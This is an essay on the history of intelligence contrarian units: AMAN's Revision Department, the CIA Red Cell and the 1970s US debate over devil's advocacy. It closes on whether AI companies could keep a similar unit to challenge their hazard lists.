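# Standing contrarian units: Israel's Revision Department, the CIA Red Cell, and whether AI companies could have one

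## What a standing contrarian unit is and which error it is meant to catch

A standing contrarian unit is a small permanent team that challenges its own organisation's assessments. Intelligence services run the best-known ones. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate (AMAN), which writes the country's main intelligence assessments, created its Revision Department after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) created its Red Cell within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies that build advanced AI now publish lists of the severe dangers they test their models for, and these lists, like intelligence estimates, can rest on a shared assumption. Whether such a company could usefully keep a contrarian unit depends a good deal on what the intelligence services' units were for and how they fared.

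### The error

Analysts share an assumption about what an adversary will do. Because each new report can be made to fit the assumption, they count it as further support and see no reason to re-examine the assumption. Their confidence can therefore hold steady while the danger grows.

On 6 October 1973, CIA analysts told senior US officials in the *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1973) that neither Israel nor the Arab states appeared "bent on initiating hostilities". They wrote that a military initiative made "little sense" for Egypt while President Sadat was trying to revive the economy and build a common Arab front, and that it would be "suicidal" for the Syrian president. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that day.

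The analysts had many warning signs and mentioned several. On 3 October the Soviet Union had begun flying the families of its civilian technicians out of Egypt, and about 1,000 people had left by 5 October. The analysts wrote that Moscow might fear a war, but that worsening Soviet-Egyptian relations could also explain the departures, and that Moscow might be using the tension as an excuse to reduce its presence. Egypt's military exercise involved more troop movement and more reservists than usual, but Egypt usually held exercises in spring and autumn. The analysts could not confirm a build-up of tanks and artillery along the Suez Canal. They thought Syria was moving troops on the Golan Heights to prepare for an Israeli attack. They did worry that Syrian fears would alarm Israel and lead to a clash that neither side had intended. Most of these interpretations are reasonable when considered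 separately.

Better evidence than this existed. In *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the CIA historian Penney (2012) describes a report of 29 September that went to very few readers and laid out a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front. Brigade commanders already had their orders. The US agencies' own post-mortem, completed that December, found the evidence inconclusive but "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate".

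Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, reduces the analysts' reasoning to a syllogism: an Arab attack could end only in disastrous defeat, any rational man could see this, and the Arab leaders were rational men, so they would not attack. Shryock was largely responsible for the post-mortems and wrote from memory and press reports, but Penney, who had the declassified papers, describes the same reasoning. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that a rational leader goes to war only if he expects to win. Sadat could expect to lose militarily and still gain, by restoring Arab prestige or by forcing other countries to press for a settlement.

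Accounts differ on whether the analysts had ever considered that leaders might fight for political ends at the risk of losing. The introduction to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a collection of released documents, says the agency's analytic directorate did not explore this possibility. That seems too strong for US intelligence as a whole. Penney quotes a National Intelligence Estimate of May 1973, a formal assessment for policymakers, which said that if Egypt attacked it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". Shryock recalls a State Department memorandum from the same spring which concluded that, in certain circumstances, the Arabs would probably attack in the autumn for mainly political reasons. Those circumstances came about over the summer.

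This makes the error harder to correct than ignorance. Some analysts had found the right explanation in the spring, but by October their colleagues were no longer considering it. More reports would probably not have changed that. Yet most of the post-mortem's recommendations, as Shryock describes them, concerned communication, crisis reporting and the volume of paper on analysts' desks. Only one directly addressed preconceptions, by proposing a systematic way to present the views of "devil's advocates". US officials debated that proposal in 1974–75 but did not set up a unit.

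### Devil's advocates, red teams and dissenters

A devil's advocate is a person or unit instructed to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the opposite. The name comes from a Vatican office. In US intelligence, devil's advocacy is one form of alternative analysis, a term for methods that test the main assessment or compete with it.

A red team plays the opponent, or attacks a plan or a system to find its weak points. In computer security and in AI companies, the term usually means a group that carries out attack tests, whereas members of the CIA Red Cell write papers. Unlike a contrarian memo, an attack test produces a result that others can check. If testers break into a company's network, they can show the record to a sceptical manager, who can ask a colleague to repeat the attack. Similarly, if testers get an AI model to give instructions for building a weapon,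 they have a transcript to show.

The writer of a contrarian memo has nothing like that to show. He argues that evidence the analysts have also seen fits another explanation at least as well. A reader can dismiss the memo without making a demonstrable mistake, and only later events settle the matter, if they ever do. But somebody has to decide what to attack before an attack test can begin. A team that looks for weapon instructions will learn very little about a danger the company never thought to put on its hazard list (the set of dangers it commits itself to tracking). Whether the list is complete is a matter for argument, and a contrarian unit can make the case that something is missing.

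Dissent can be assigned, when someone argues against a view because it is his job, or authentic, when he believes what he is arguing. *Constructing Cassandra* (Jones 2009), a doctoral thesis on four strategic surprises that the CIA failed to foresee, collects cases of authentic dissent. In 1962 John McCone, who as Director of Central Intelligence headed both the CIA and US intelligence as a whole, warned that the Soviet Union would probably put missiles in Cuba. His warning came months before the United States found them there, and it contradicted his own agency's estimate. In 1999 Michael Scheuer, who ran the CIA's bin Laden unit, bypassed his superiors and emailed the Director about al-Qaeda. Within days, according to Jones, the agency had taken him off his duties and made him a junior librarian.

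Cases like Scheuer's are an argument for assigning dissent, because nobody can accuse a person of disloyalty for doing the job he was given. They are weaker as evidence that dissenters are usually right. Jones starts from surprises and looks back for people who predicted them, which leaves out the many confident dissenters who predicted disasters that never happened.

### Three occupational hazards

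The three-page CIA memo *Challenge Mechanism* (1974) lists three "occupational hazards" to which US post-mortems had found analysts prone. The deputy chief of the staff division that produced those post-mortems, whose name the CIA has withheld, wrote the memo that November. The three hazards give a contrarian unit a more specific target than error in general.

The first item on the official's list is preconceptions, "the tendency to discount information that runs counter to long-held convictions". The October war is the obvious example, but Cyprus may be more telling because that crisis came only seven months after the post-mortem on the war. US analysts knew that Ionides, the Greek strongman, wanted to unite the island with Greece. But in early July 1974 they suggested that there was no immediate crisis, relying on a report from an "untested source" that he would not move soon. In mid-July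 Athens sponsored a coup on Cyprus, and Turkey invaded within the week. According to Shryock, the reviewers thought the analysts might have reasoned that risking war with Turkey would be irrational and that Ionides, though eccentric, was not irrational. If so, they had repeated their reasoning of October 1973 about a different leader.

The official uses the term "reinforcing consensus" for a group's hold over its members, in which individual analysts' doubts disappear into the collective view. The Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* recounts that on 4 October 1973 an intern who believed war was coming briefed the CIA. The CIA's people were sceptical, and that afternoon the US agencies said in a joint report that they did not expect war. Shryock describes what is probably the same briefing as unofficial, unwritten and given to a handful of officials.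 The post-mortem team searched the published intelligence for anything resembling a warning and found none. US analysts also found it hard to depart from Israel's judgement of its own security, as Penney notes, although the writers of the CIA's bulletin could see that the Israelis had become much less relaxed since 1 October.

The "current intelligence syndrome" is the tendency of analysts who must publish on today's cables to lose sight of the larger question. A version of it preceded India's nuclear test of May 1974. Shryock relates that about a year and a half earlier, a National Intelligence Estimate had concluded that India could explode a device at almost any time, and might. After that, reports on the subject nearly stopped, and so did the articles. In the months before the test, US intelligence publications ignored the possibility. The post-mortem team asked whether everyone had felt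 that the estimate discharged their duty, and could answer only "perhaps". Still, an analyst who spends the day on incoming reports could easily stop thinking about a subject when none come in.

The official therefore concluded that a rival group with the same background, knowledge and access as the analysts "would inevitably suffer the same weaknesses". The official wanted knowledgeable outsiders, such as former Kremlinologists or a young case officer just back from the field, who did not read all the daily reporting or share the analysts' assumptions.

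### What to compare, and what success would be

The Israeli and American units differ in size, rank and working habits, but they can be compared on four properties, as can anything an AI company might set up.

| Property | What it covers | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Which assessments the unit may challenge, who picks the subjects, what material its members may read | The unit takes on the assessment on which most depends, unprompted, with the same evidence the analysts have |
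| Independence | Whom its head answers to, who decides its members' next jobs, where the members come from | Members contradict senior people without harm to their careers, and do not start from the analysts' assumptions |
| Products | What its members write, how often and for whom | A paper puts a definite alternative before someone who can act on it, in time |
| Reputation | How analysts and decision-makers regard the unit | Readers who disagree with a paper still reopen the question and answer the argument |

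These can conflict. A unit far from the analysts escapes their assumptions but also knows less, and its readers know this. Shryock met the same problem when choosing people to write post-mortems, because those who had not been involved tended to be more objective but less expert than those who had. A unit's products are the easiest thing to judge from documents. Evidence on its reputation calls for more caution because it comes mostly from people who served in the unit or had to put up with it.

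The table deliberately omits how often the unit turns out to be right. If the main assessment is correct 95 times in 100, a unit that opposes it every time will be wrong 95 times, but could still be worth its small budget if it prompted a second look in one of the other five. Its errors also do harm, however. In February 1975 a member of the United States Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads, persuaded his colleagues to change an estimate at the last minute to warn of a possible Arab attack on Israel within days. Shryock writes that the supporting paper from the member's agency gave a distorted picture of Soviet-Egyptian relations and left officials indignant or confused. No attack came. If a unit's members cause many such episodes, officials will not listen to it when the main assessment is wrong.

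### Why assigned dissent is easy to discount

A unit that has orders to disagree gives its readers a ready excuse for ignoring it, because disagreeing is its job. The excuse has some merit, as an invented example shows. Five of 100 assessments are wrong. A well-informed colleague who objects only when he has real doubts objects to three of those five and to ten of the 95 right ones. Three of his 13 objections are justified, so a reader who hears one should raise the chance that the assessment is wrong from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent, even before considering his arguments. An objection raises that chance whenever a colleague is more likely to object to a wrong assessment than to a right one. A unit that must object to all 100 is justified in only five cases, so its objection alone leaves the reader's estimate at 5 per cent.

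When a unit is assigned to dissent, readers learn nothing from the fact that it disagrees and have to judge the argument itself. If the unit can choose its targets, its disagreement is somewhat more informative, because it doesn't object to everything. But the head of the unit can then choose safe targets, or be pressured to.

The official who wrote the CIA memo accepted that analysts would have no obligation to change their views after a challenge, and that its influence would depend on its quality. That is a lot to expect of a written challenge. The State Department memorandum of spring 1973 gave the likely season of the attack and the motive for it, but by October the analysts had forgotten it.

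## Israel sets up a department to contradict its analysts, 1973–1983

In 1973 Israel's analysts relied on more specific assumptions than the one that misled the Americans. They thought Egypt would not go to war until it got advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc, because without them it could not offset the Israeli Air Force or hit targets deep inside Israel. They also thought Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call these two assumptions "the conception".

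The conception was based on reliable information about Egyptian planning, and events before 1973 seemed to confirm it several times. But it went out of date during 1972, when Sadat settled on a smaller war that did not require the aircraft or the missiles. His army would use the weapons it already had to take a limited strip of the Sinai under the protection of improved air defences, and so start a political process that might return the land Israel had captured in 1967.

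An analyst who checked each month whether the aircraft had arrived would have found that they had not and counted this as evidence against war. AMAN's analysts failed to notice that Sadat had stopped waiting for the aircraft. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later claimed he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Zeira, AMAN's director, denied it.

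Other warnings arrived. King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person several weeks before the attack. AMAN had information that Egypt had let its soldiers break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4–5 October, its interceptors learned that Soviet advisers' families were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he kept to the conception. The army relied on early warning to call up its reserves, so it called them up too late to defend the fronts adequately. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the 19 days of the war.

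Zeira was uneasy about a fact that did not fit, but his analysts had given him no worked-out alternative that it could support.

### Lieutenant Siman-Tov and the commission

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov served on the intelligence staff of Southern Command, the part of the army that faced Egypt. In papers of 1 and 3 October, he argued that the Egyptian exercise along the Suez Canal might be cover for preparations to attack. His superior, the command's chief intelligence officer, left this view out of its reports, and Zeira learned of the papers only months after the war.

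Zeira had explained away stronger evidence than Lieutenant Siman-Tov's reading of troop movements, and might well have explained this away too. But nobody at AMAN's headquarters ever weighed Siman-Tov's argument, because one officer's editorial decision kept it from them. A devil's advocate at headquarters could have helped only if he was entitled to see what junior officers in the commands were writing.

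Ministers raised the question of an inquiry into these failures on the second day of fighting, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*, and a week later Meir told them that an inquiry would come at the proper time but that "heads would not roll". Under public pressure, she set up the Agranat Commission on 21 November 1973. The commission wrote in the preface to its interim report (Agranat Commission, 1974) that the Cabinet had asked it to examine the information available before the war, the assessments and decisions that followed from it, and the army's readiness.

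The Agranat Commission consisted of Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, another Supreme Court judge, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff. It held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Its interim report of 1 April 1974 called for removing Zeira, his deputy for estimates Arieh Shalev, and the head of the Research Department's Egyptian branch. Two days later CIA analysts predicted that the report would only partly satisfy the government's critics, who would probably complain that the commission had avoided the question of political responsibility. Meir resigned just over a week after the report came out.

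The commission also recommended giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser and ending AMAN's monopoly on national assessments by building up research in the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the army's regional commands. It recommended that AMAN establish a mechanism for critical thinking and encourage a culture of it, so that its analysts would stop producing a single agreed view. The commission hardly discussed how analysts should test their assumptions, so the new department's officers had to invent the methods themselves.

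### Whose idea the department was

In some accounts the commission recommended the Revision Department, and in others AMAN created it on its own initiative. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the commission had asked for a mechanism of critical thinking but, judging by summaries of its recommendations, had not specified what kind.

The fullest history of the department is *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), which Maarachot, the Israeli army's publishing house, brought out in 2023. David Sternberg, a former head of the department, wrote it with two other intelligence veterans. They treat the department, a procedure for dissenting papers, and competition between agencies as products of the war and of commission conclusions that Israel put into practice. In their account, the commission inspired the department but did not necessarily design it as a small office of professional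 objectors.

The dates fit that reading. Sternberg and his co-authors say the department began in 1974, and the Maarachot bibliography lists a summary of its first year dated 18 November 1975, so its officers probably started work around November 1974. By then AMAN had the interim report. *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, from the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive, says the interim report already contained recommendations about the intelligence agencies. The commission did not submit its final report until 30 January 1975. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released*, the commission at first published only the introductions to its second and final reports. That secrecy may have helped the competing versions survive.

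The evidence best supports the view that the commission recommended the function and AMAN decided to create a department for it. Only an explicit reference to such a department in the commission's own text would support the stronger claim that the commission ordered its creation.

AMAN chose an unhelpful name for the unit. The Hebrew word, *bakara*, means control or review. Sternberg and his colleagues complain that it sounds mechanical and shares a root with the word for criticism, so people expect pedantry and hindsight. The press preferred *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for "the contrary is probable", which is also the name of the unit's opposing papers.

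### Six rights

Amos Gilboa, a retired brigadier general who served in AMAN, lists the rights the unit's officers had. Each right blocked one way of getting rid of an unwelcome argument.

The officers could choose their own subjects. If the head of research had set their agenda, he would probably not have sent them to attack the assessment he was surest of, which in 1973 was the conception. But this freedom helps only if officers have the nerve to choose dangerous subjects, since they can also choose harmless ones.

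Nobody could veto their papers. Siman-Tov had lacked this protection, and his superior could suppress his view by leaving out a few paragraphs, without needing to refute or punish him.

The department's staff could read raw intercepts and agents' reports as well as the analysts' finished papers. A critic who reads only finished papers sees what their writers thought worth including, and so adopts their sense of what matters. *Challenge Mechanism*, written by a CIA official, favors challengers who read less of the daily reporting. AMAN instead chose people who knew what the analysts knew and had come up through the same service. An analyst could not easily tell them that they had missed a report, but their independence had to come from their assignment to contradict the analysts.

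Seats at meetings served a related purpose, because an assessment often takes shape in discussion weeks before anyone writes it down. A critic who waits for the written version may object only after his readers have acted on the assessment.

Their papers could also go to national leaders. The director (Zeira in October 1973) had the most invested in AMAN's assessment, and he would otherwise have decided whether anyone outside AMAN heard the objection.

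Finally, the officers were free from liability for what they wrote. They needed this more than ordinary analysts did, because most of their objections would turn out to be wrong. The commission's dismissals had mainly affected intelligence officers, and Amos Yadlin, who later directed AMAN, thought the memory of 1973 had left its analysts hesitant and over-cautious. An objector who could lose his post over a false alarm would soon learn to raise only safe objections. With this protection, though, little restrains a careless objector except his readers' opinion of him.

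These rights protect the writing and delivery of a paper, but they do not oblige anyone to answer it, and no regulation could make a minister take it seriously. Michael (2023) reviews the 2023 history in *קשה דרכה של הבקרה המודיעינית ופתלתלה, אך אין בלתה* ("The path of intelligence control is hard and winding, but there is no other") and reports the history's finding that the department was more effective when AMAN's director had more trust in its head. That finding comes from insiders and is hard to check, but it fits how the unit was built, because its officers drew their standing from the organisation whose judgements they were supposed to undermine. Sternberg and his colleagues call this position paradoxical.

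### A colonel and a lieutenant colonel

The unit consisted of a colonel, a lieutenant colonel and administrative staff. In its early years it was part of the body it criticised. Its first-year summary is titled "Control in the Research Department", and a March 1979 paper on its work came from the office of AMAN's assistant director for research. In 1983 the unit moved out and began reporting directly to AMAN's director. The order formally establishing it as a department is dated 12 March 1984, probably after the decision had been made.

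Until then the head of the unit had answered to the head of research, whose analysts he was contradicting. The change removed the most obvious pressure on him, since the head of research could no longer decide his next appointment or suppress his papers. But AMAN's director presents the same assessments to the government as his own. If the director believes them as firmly as Zeira did, the head of the unit still answers to someone committed to the views he is supposed to challenge.

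The new line did not end the friction. The department's archive holds a May 1984 paper by Colonel Efraim Kam titled "Control and Research: Rules of the Game". A July 1986 document is titled "Control Note (Unnecessary)". The archive also holds a 1987 paper by Kam on the blurring of the boundary between control and research.

Two officers could check only a small part of the Research Department's work. Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior AMAN officer, has described a later piece of revision work on whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat had deliberately started the uprising of 2000. He spent about a month shut in a room, going through all the evidence. At that rate, two officers could complete at most two dozen papers a year, if they attended no meetings, answered no responses to their papers and took no leave. The Research Department's analysts covered every army and government in the region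 every day.

The department could reopen a few large questions, but according to the Maarachot chapter on working methods, a small body cannot write on every subject or keep up with events, and its officers cannot become expert in some fields quickly enough. The choice of subjects also carries risks. If the officers criticise one subject too often, the analysts concerned stop believing in their objectivity, and if they keep to a single field, colleagues see them as specialists. Covering too many topics devalues the department's work, and if it writes too few papers, people forget it exists. Some heads of the department also wanted to review operations, intelligence collection and military planning, but they struggled to establish either the expertise or the right to do so.

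A unit this small cannot know more than the analysts overall, and its former officers do not claim that it did. Sternberg and his colleagues point out in another Maarachot chapter that if the department proved itself by the accuracy of its forecasts, the obvious step would be to replace the whole research apparatus with it.

### How the officers challenge an assessment

Sternberg and his colleagues extend a classification that two of the department's officers published in 2017. It sorts half a century of practice into four approaches. The officers of the 1970s may not have used all of them, but the differences matter for anyone who wants to copy the unit, because a reader can learn something different from each approach.

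| Approach | What the officers do | What their disagreement tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| *Ipcha mistabra* | Take the exact opposite of the prevailing assessment and build a complete case for it, whether or not they believe it | Nothing by itself, since the task requires it. The reader has to judge the case |
| Shadow | Study all the same information independently and report what they really think | That a second informed judgement differs, and at which points |
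| Alternative thinking | Raise questions and possibilities that the analysts have not considered | That something may be missing, even if the existing assessment is right |
| Peer review | Examine the existing argument for its strong, weak and unclear points | How well the argument holds up |

The first approach, long the department's main method, is to argue the opposite of what the analysts conclude. Suppose the analysts judge that Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, does not intend to start a round of fighting next summer. The objecting officer writes that Hamas does intend to, including every observation and argument that supports this and leaving out whatever contradicts it. Because the result is deliberately one-sided, the method suits readers who will also read the analysts and have time to compare.

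Every such paper begins with a short statement of the prevailing view, which the officers often find the hardest part because analysts seldom write precisely enough to contradict. In an example from the book, an assessment states that the risk of miscalculation has made war more likely, but not how likely war is. If war breaks out, the analysts can say they warned of it, and if it does not, they can say that the chance was never high or that Israel prevented the war by acting on their warning.

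The officers can look for a firmer statement in a written plan or a decision-maker's query. Failing that, they reconstruct the view from records of discussions and presentations, or take a version of it from the press, academics or foreign diplomats. Using an outsider's version is risky, because the analysts can reply that they never held that view. Still, forcing them to say plainly what they think may be the exercise's most reliable benefit, since it does not depend on the objector being right. In their epilogue, Sternberg and his colleagues similarly define the unit's success as stirring up competition over interpretation, so that researchers spell out their assumptions for themselves and their readers.

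The officers also have to decide how confrontational to be. They can collect tips in the corridors, consult retired officials and publish without notice. That gets attention and raises doubts, but a small office depends on access and goodwill. Colleagues who feel ambushed stop inviting its members to meetings, and its next paper then misses something that everyone there knew. Or they can work with the analysts, show them drafts and include them in a joint team. The analysts take such criticism less personally and may quietly absorb it. But the larger, more confident group can win the officer over to its view, and it becomes awkward for him to criticize people harshly after working with them for weeks. Sternberg and his co-authors recommend a middle course but give no rule for finding it.

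### Channels for people who really disagree

Besides the department's assigned dissent, AMAN and the rest of the system opened channels for analysts who actually disagreed. An analyst who disagreed with the agreed assessment had the right to take his minority view to the director, and could also set it out in an "Another Opinion" paper so that readers could see that a member of the research staff dissented and why. Research departments in the regional commands, along with stronger research in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry, gave national leaders assessments from people who did not answer to AMAN's head of research.

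These channels would have helped Siman-Tov more than the Revision Department would have. He had a definite view, based on evidence he knew well, and needed to get it past one superior. Because "Another Opinion" papers are voluntary, receiving one is also a sign that somebody close to the evidence is worried.

The weakness of dissenting papers is that they depend on someone disagreeing and being willing to tell the director. If everyone in the Research Department had accepted the conception, there might have been no papers at all, and AMAN needed a department to contradict its analysts in that situation. The two arrangements guard against different failures, so neither can replace the other.

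### The tenth man

Many people outside Israel know a version of this idea as the "tenth man" rule. In the film *World War Z* (2013), an Israeli intelligence official uses the rule to explain why his country was ready for a plague of zombies. If nine advisers reach the same conclusion from the same information, the tenth must disagree and investigate on the assumption that the others are wrong, however far-fetched that seems. Max Brooks's 2006 novel, on which the film is based, also contains a version of the rule.

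Sternberg and his colleagues retell the scene on the first page of their introduction as an example of critical thinking in popular culture. They pair it with the American investor John Templeton's maxim that one should follow ten engineers who agree on how to build a bridge but avoid a share that ten analysts agree is cheap. They do not claim that AMAN ever used either rule, although Michael notes that they had access to its internal documents, some still classified. They describe the department's methods without mentioning anything like a count of nine against one.

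Brooks may have heard of the real department and turned it into a better story. If so, he changed its most important features. The tenth man is an ordinary member of the group, with the same reports and habits of mind as the other nine, and he has to object only when they agree. Objecting was the regular job of the Revision Department's officers, who chose their own subjects and could challenge a view on which the analysts were already divided.

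## The United States studies the idea and declines it, 1973–1985

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. On 27 October 1973 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state, that US analysts had failed to give a clear warning. He agreed with Kissinger's earlier remark that the problem was less in finding facts than in interpreting them. "Somehow we must build into our analytical process an automatic challenge" to the consensus, he wrote. By "automatic" he presumably meant that the challenge would happen even if nobody doubted the consensus, since few people had doubted it that October.

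James Marchio, who spent 11 years evaluating analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, gives the fullest account of this idea's fate in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*. Colby told his staff to find ways to keep managers and group consensus from burying serious disagreement. In December they recommended several measures to the United States Intelligence Board, including a challenge mechanism outside the intelligence agencies. The covering memo included a parenthetical remark that everyone wanted such a mechanism and that the disagreement would be over the details.

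### The trials and the study

In January 1974 Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, then asked Colby how to make the role permanent. He suggested that the National Intelligence Officers, senior officials who each oversaw the estimates on a region or subject, could name an advocate to look for loopholes in earlier papers. Where agencies already disagreed, the dissenting agency could do the job. For estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, he proposed an annex with an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such. By November the staff had used an experimental advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy.

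Graham gave the full study to the Product Review Division, the part of Colby's staff that also produced the post-mortems. It was due in June, and the division finished it on 19 November. To learn whether a permanent mechanism was feasible, its staff mainly interviewed National Intelligence Officers and current and former heads of the offices that produced analysis, reasoning that no scheme would work without them. The interviews were a sensible way to learn what managers would tolerate, but they were a poor test of whether analysts needed challenging, because the advocate would be attacking the interviewees' own work. Most of the interviewees opposed making challenge permanent.

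The division's staff observed that managers generally found the arrangements least likely to have a real effect on analysts the most acceptable. The staff's options ranged from a single ad hoc challenger, to a panel of three or four eminent people, to a new office as large as the entire National Intelligence Officer system. The Red Cell of 2001 would fall somewhere in the middle of that range.

They also found a gap that Colby had helped create. Until 1973, the Office of National Estimates drafted the most important assessments, and its senior board questioned every paper, with one or more members acting in practice as devil's advocate. The National Intelligence Officers who replaced the office had no drafting staff and had to borrow analysts from offices that worked mainly on the day's news.

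### Four objections

Some managers told the interviewers that the role drives a devil's advocate towards ever more extreme positions, partly because he and everyone else know that he is playing a part. This worry is serious, because an advocate who does not hold the view has less reason to drop a refuted point than a sincere dissenter, who wants to be right, and colleagues who know he is acting have less reason to refute him carefully.

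Still, a position can look extreme and be correct. On 5 October 1973, a paper predicting that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day would have looked extreme. The harm comes from overstating a case or making one that no observation could count against. Graham's labelled annex would have kept readers from mistaking the advocate's view for a real one, but would not have stopped the advocate from overstating the case.

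The CIA memo of 27 November 1974, a reply to the study, contained a better answer. The CIA released it without the writer's name, but Marchio attributes it to Shryock. Shryock proposed that anyone in the intelligence agencies who thought a paper badly misguided or weak, and perhaps even the paper's readers, could write a "challenge" memorandum to the person responsible for it. Nobody would have to pretend to disagree. He took the idea from Colby's new Alerting Memorandum, which any agency could propose when it believed policymakers needed a warning. Shryock thought Colby would only have to explain the scheme to the Intelligence Board and say "Let's do it."

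Shryock's scheme removes the artificiality, but it also gives up the automatic challenge that Colby had asked for. If everyone accepts the consensus in a given month, nobody writes a challenge. Shryock hoped that outsiders with a fresh perspective would then supply one, but he did not require anyone to look for flaws in the consensus.

George Carver, who headed the National Intelligence Officers, thought an advocate's paper would confuse policymakers. One of the officers asked what they were supposed to do with a second position they had no grounds for believing, and whether they should simply ask policymakers to worry about it. A busy official who receives two opposed cases, with no guidance on how likely each is, may well be worse informed than one who receives a single judgement with an honest probability. The official with two cases may also pick the one that suits him.

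Shryock avoided this difficulty by sending challenges only to the analysts. But nobody outside would then know when an analyst ignored one, whereas the officers of AMAN's Revision Department could write to national leaders. Some evidence also suggests that readers wanted more disagreement than the managers supposed. In June 1973 Kissinger asked Colby to bring out alternative interpretations and spare him consensus language, and a 1977 CIA study found that many readers of national estimates wanted every informed view they could get. Kissinger did not always act on this preference. In 1970 Richard Helms, then the Director, sent him a new kind of paper on Soviet strategic weapons, intended for Nixon. Kissinger replied that playing devil's advocate might occasionally be productive, but he found the paper too much of a general essay and never passed it on. Carver's objection seems strongest when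 an advocate has built a case from thin evidence, and weak when informed people actually hold the minority view.

Carver's sharpest complaint was that the idea showed too little respect for the analysts. In a memo of 12 February 1975 headed "Devilish Advocacy", he wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. He thought that assumption showed a "disquieting lack of confidence" in the analysts' professionalism and knowledge. Carver did not go this far, but if a director pays people to contradict every estimate, readers may conclude that he trusts none of the estimates, and analysts may take less trouble over judgements that someone will attack regardless.

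But a standing check implies only that errors happen and can do serious harm. A company that hires auditors is not accusing its accountants of fraud. Carver partly conceded this in the same memo. He accepted that his officers had to be especially careful with papers on which almost everyone agreed and with those where a mistake could be disastrous. Shryock had already been blunter, finding the managers' comments persuasive "and a little frightening" because they appeared to think that producers of intelligence were almost always right and that everybody else should leave them alone.

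The most widely supported objection was that analysts' findings should be challenged during ordinary drafting. A former head of CIA analysis said that dissent was best handled at the working level, as early as possible. The chief of the staff that coordinated the agencies thought the head of each production office should get his analysts to question their own findings from the outset. Early critics know the evidence, and the analysts can still change their minds easily. A late challenger faces a text that several agencies have already negotiated.

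But this system was operating in October 1973. Drafters, branch chiefs, division chiefs and colleagues in other agencies could all have questioned the judgement that the Arabs would not attack. Because most of them shared the assumption behind it, each review added little. The managers regretted the loss of the old estimates office, whose board had been a more independent check. But that board was also in place in 1962, when the office produced the estimate on Cuba that McCone contradicted.

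In January 1975, while officials were still commenting on the study, Colby received the post-mortem on the Cyprus crisis. His reviewers partly blamed "the familiar analytical bias that ultimately reason and rationality will prevail." They told him that ordinary drafting had again let through the mistake made before the October 1973 war, and encouraged him to establish a system of devil's advocacy.

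Other objections were practical. Papers for the National Security Council often had very tight deadlines, and the managers disagreed about whether an advocate should come in before or after the first draft. A former head of CIA analysis said that someone might play the role once, as George Ball had, but that it would not work in general. Ball, an under secretary of state, had questioned Vietnam policy inside the Johnson administration. Senior officials had repeatedly dismissed his arguments, and Marchio thinks the memory of this may have made the intelligence agencies more hesitant.

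### General Wilson's compromise

Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a proposal in February 1975. He had mixed feelings. He favoured regular challenge, particularly as part of normal production, but saw pitfalls in a separate institution for it. Under his plan the National Intelligence Officers would make sure that papers represented minority views, and would report the main disputes to the Director or the Intelligence Board. Carver would also appoint a devil's advocate, normally only when an interagency paper met one of three conditions:

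- it was of unusual significance to US interests and policies;
- it contained clearly controversial judgements; or
- it made estimates that, if wrong, would probably have very important and adverse effects on US attitudes and policies.

The advocate would be a senior officer who worked on the paper throughout, arguing the dissenting case and seeking out other dissenters. When a mistake could do very serious damage, he and the responsible National Intelligence Officer would report in writing to the Director or the Board.

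The third condition is the most useful because it depends on how much harm an error would do, so it can pick out a paper on which everybody agrees. The test of controversy tends to pick papers that already have critics. The agencies' joint report of 4 October 1973 could have met the third condition, but war began two days later, which left little time to appoint an advocate, let alone for him to persuade anyone. The conditions also require a paper to challenge. Before India's nuclear test, the analysts had almost stopped writing about the subject, so an advocate would have had little to contradict.

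A larger weakness of the compromise was that Carver would choose when to appoint a devil's advocate, for papers that his own officers managed. He had just told Wilson that an elaborate, formal devil's advocate was not the best way to tackle the problem. The heads of Israel's Revision Department could at least choose their own subjects.

Marchio has found no record that Colby decided anything in response, or that the Intelligence Board discussed the matter further. He thinks Colby may have had no objection to the National Intelligence Officers considering alternatives along the lines Wilson suggested. The documents contain no formal rejection of the idea, but the officials it would have affected had reduced it to an occasional appointment, which the Director then did not order.

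### Team A and Team B

The best-known American exercise in competing analysis came a year later. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competitive analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, were gaining influence and thought US intelligence was underrating the Soviet threat. Colby put the board off by promising that the next estimate would address its concerns. The board asked again in spring 1976, and George H. W. Bush, who was by then Director, agreed. Marchio sees no documentary link between this exercise and Wilson's proposal, although Graham took part in both episodes.

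The organisers set up three pairs of teams to study Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The A Teams were analysts already updating the estimate on Soviet intercontinental forces. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the B Teams. Two of the pairs worked together constructively and without publicity. The third B Team, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote what Marchio calls a lengthy polemic intended to discredit the opposing analysts. Someone soon leaked it, which angered Bush.

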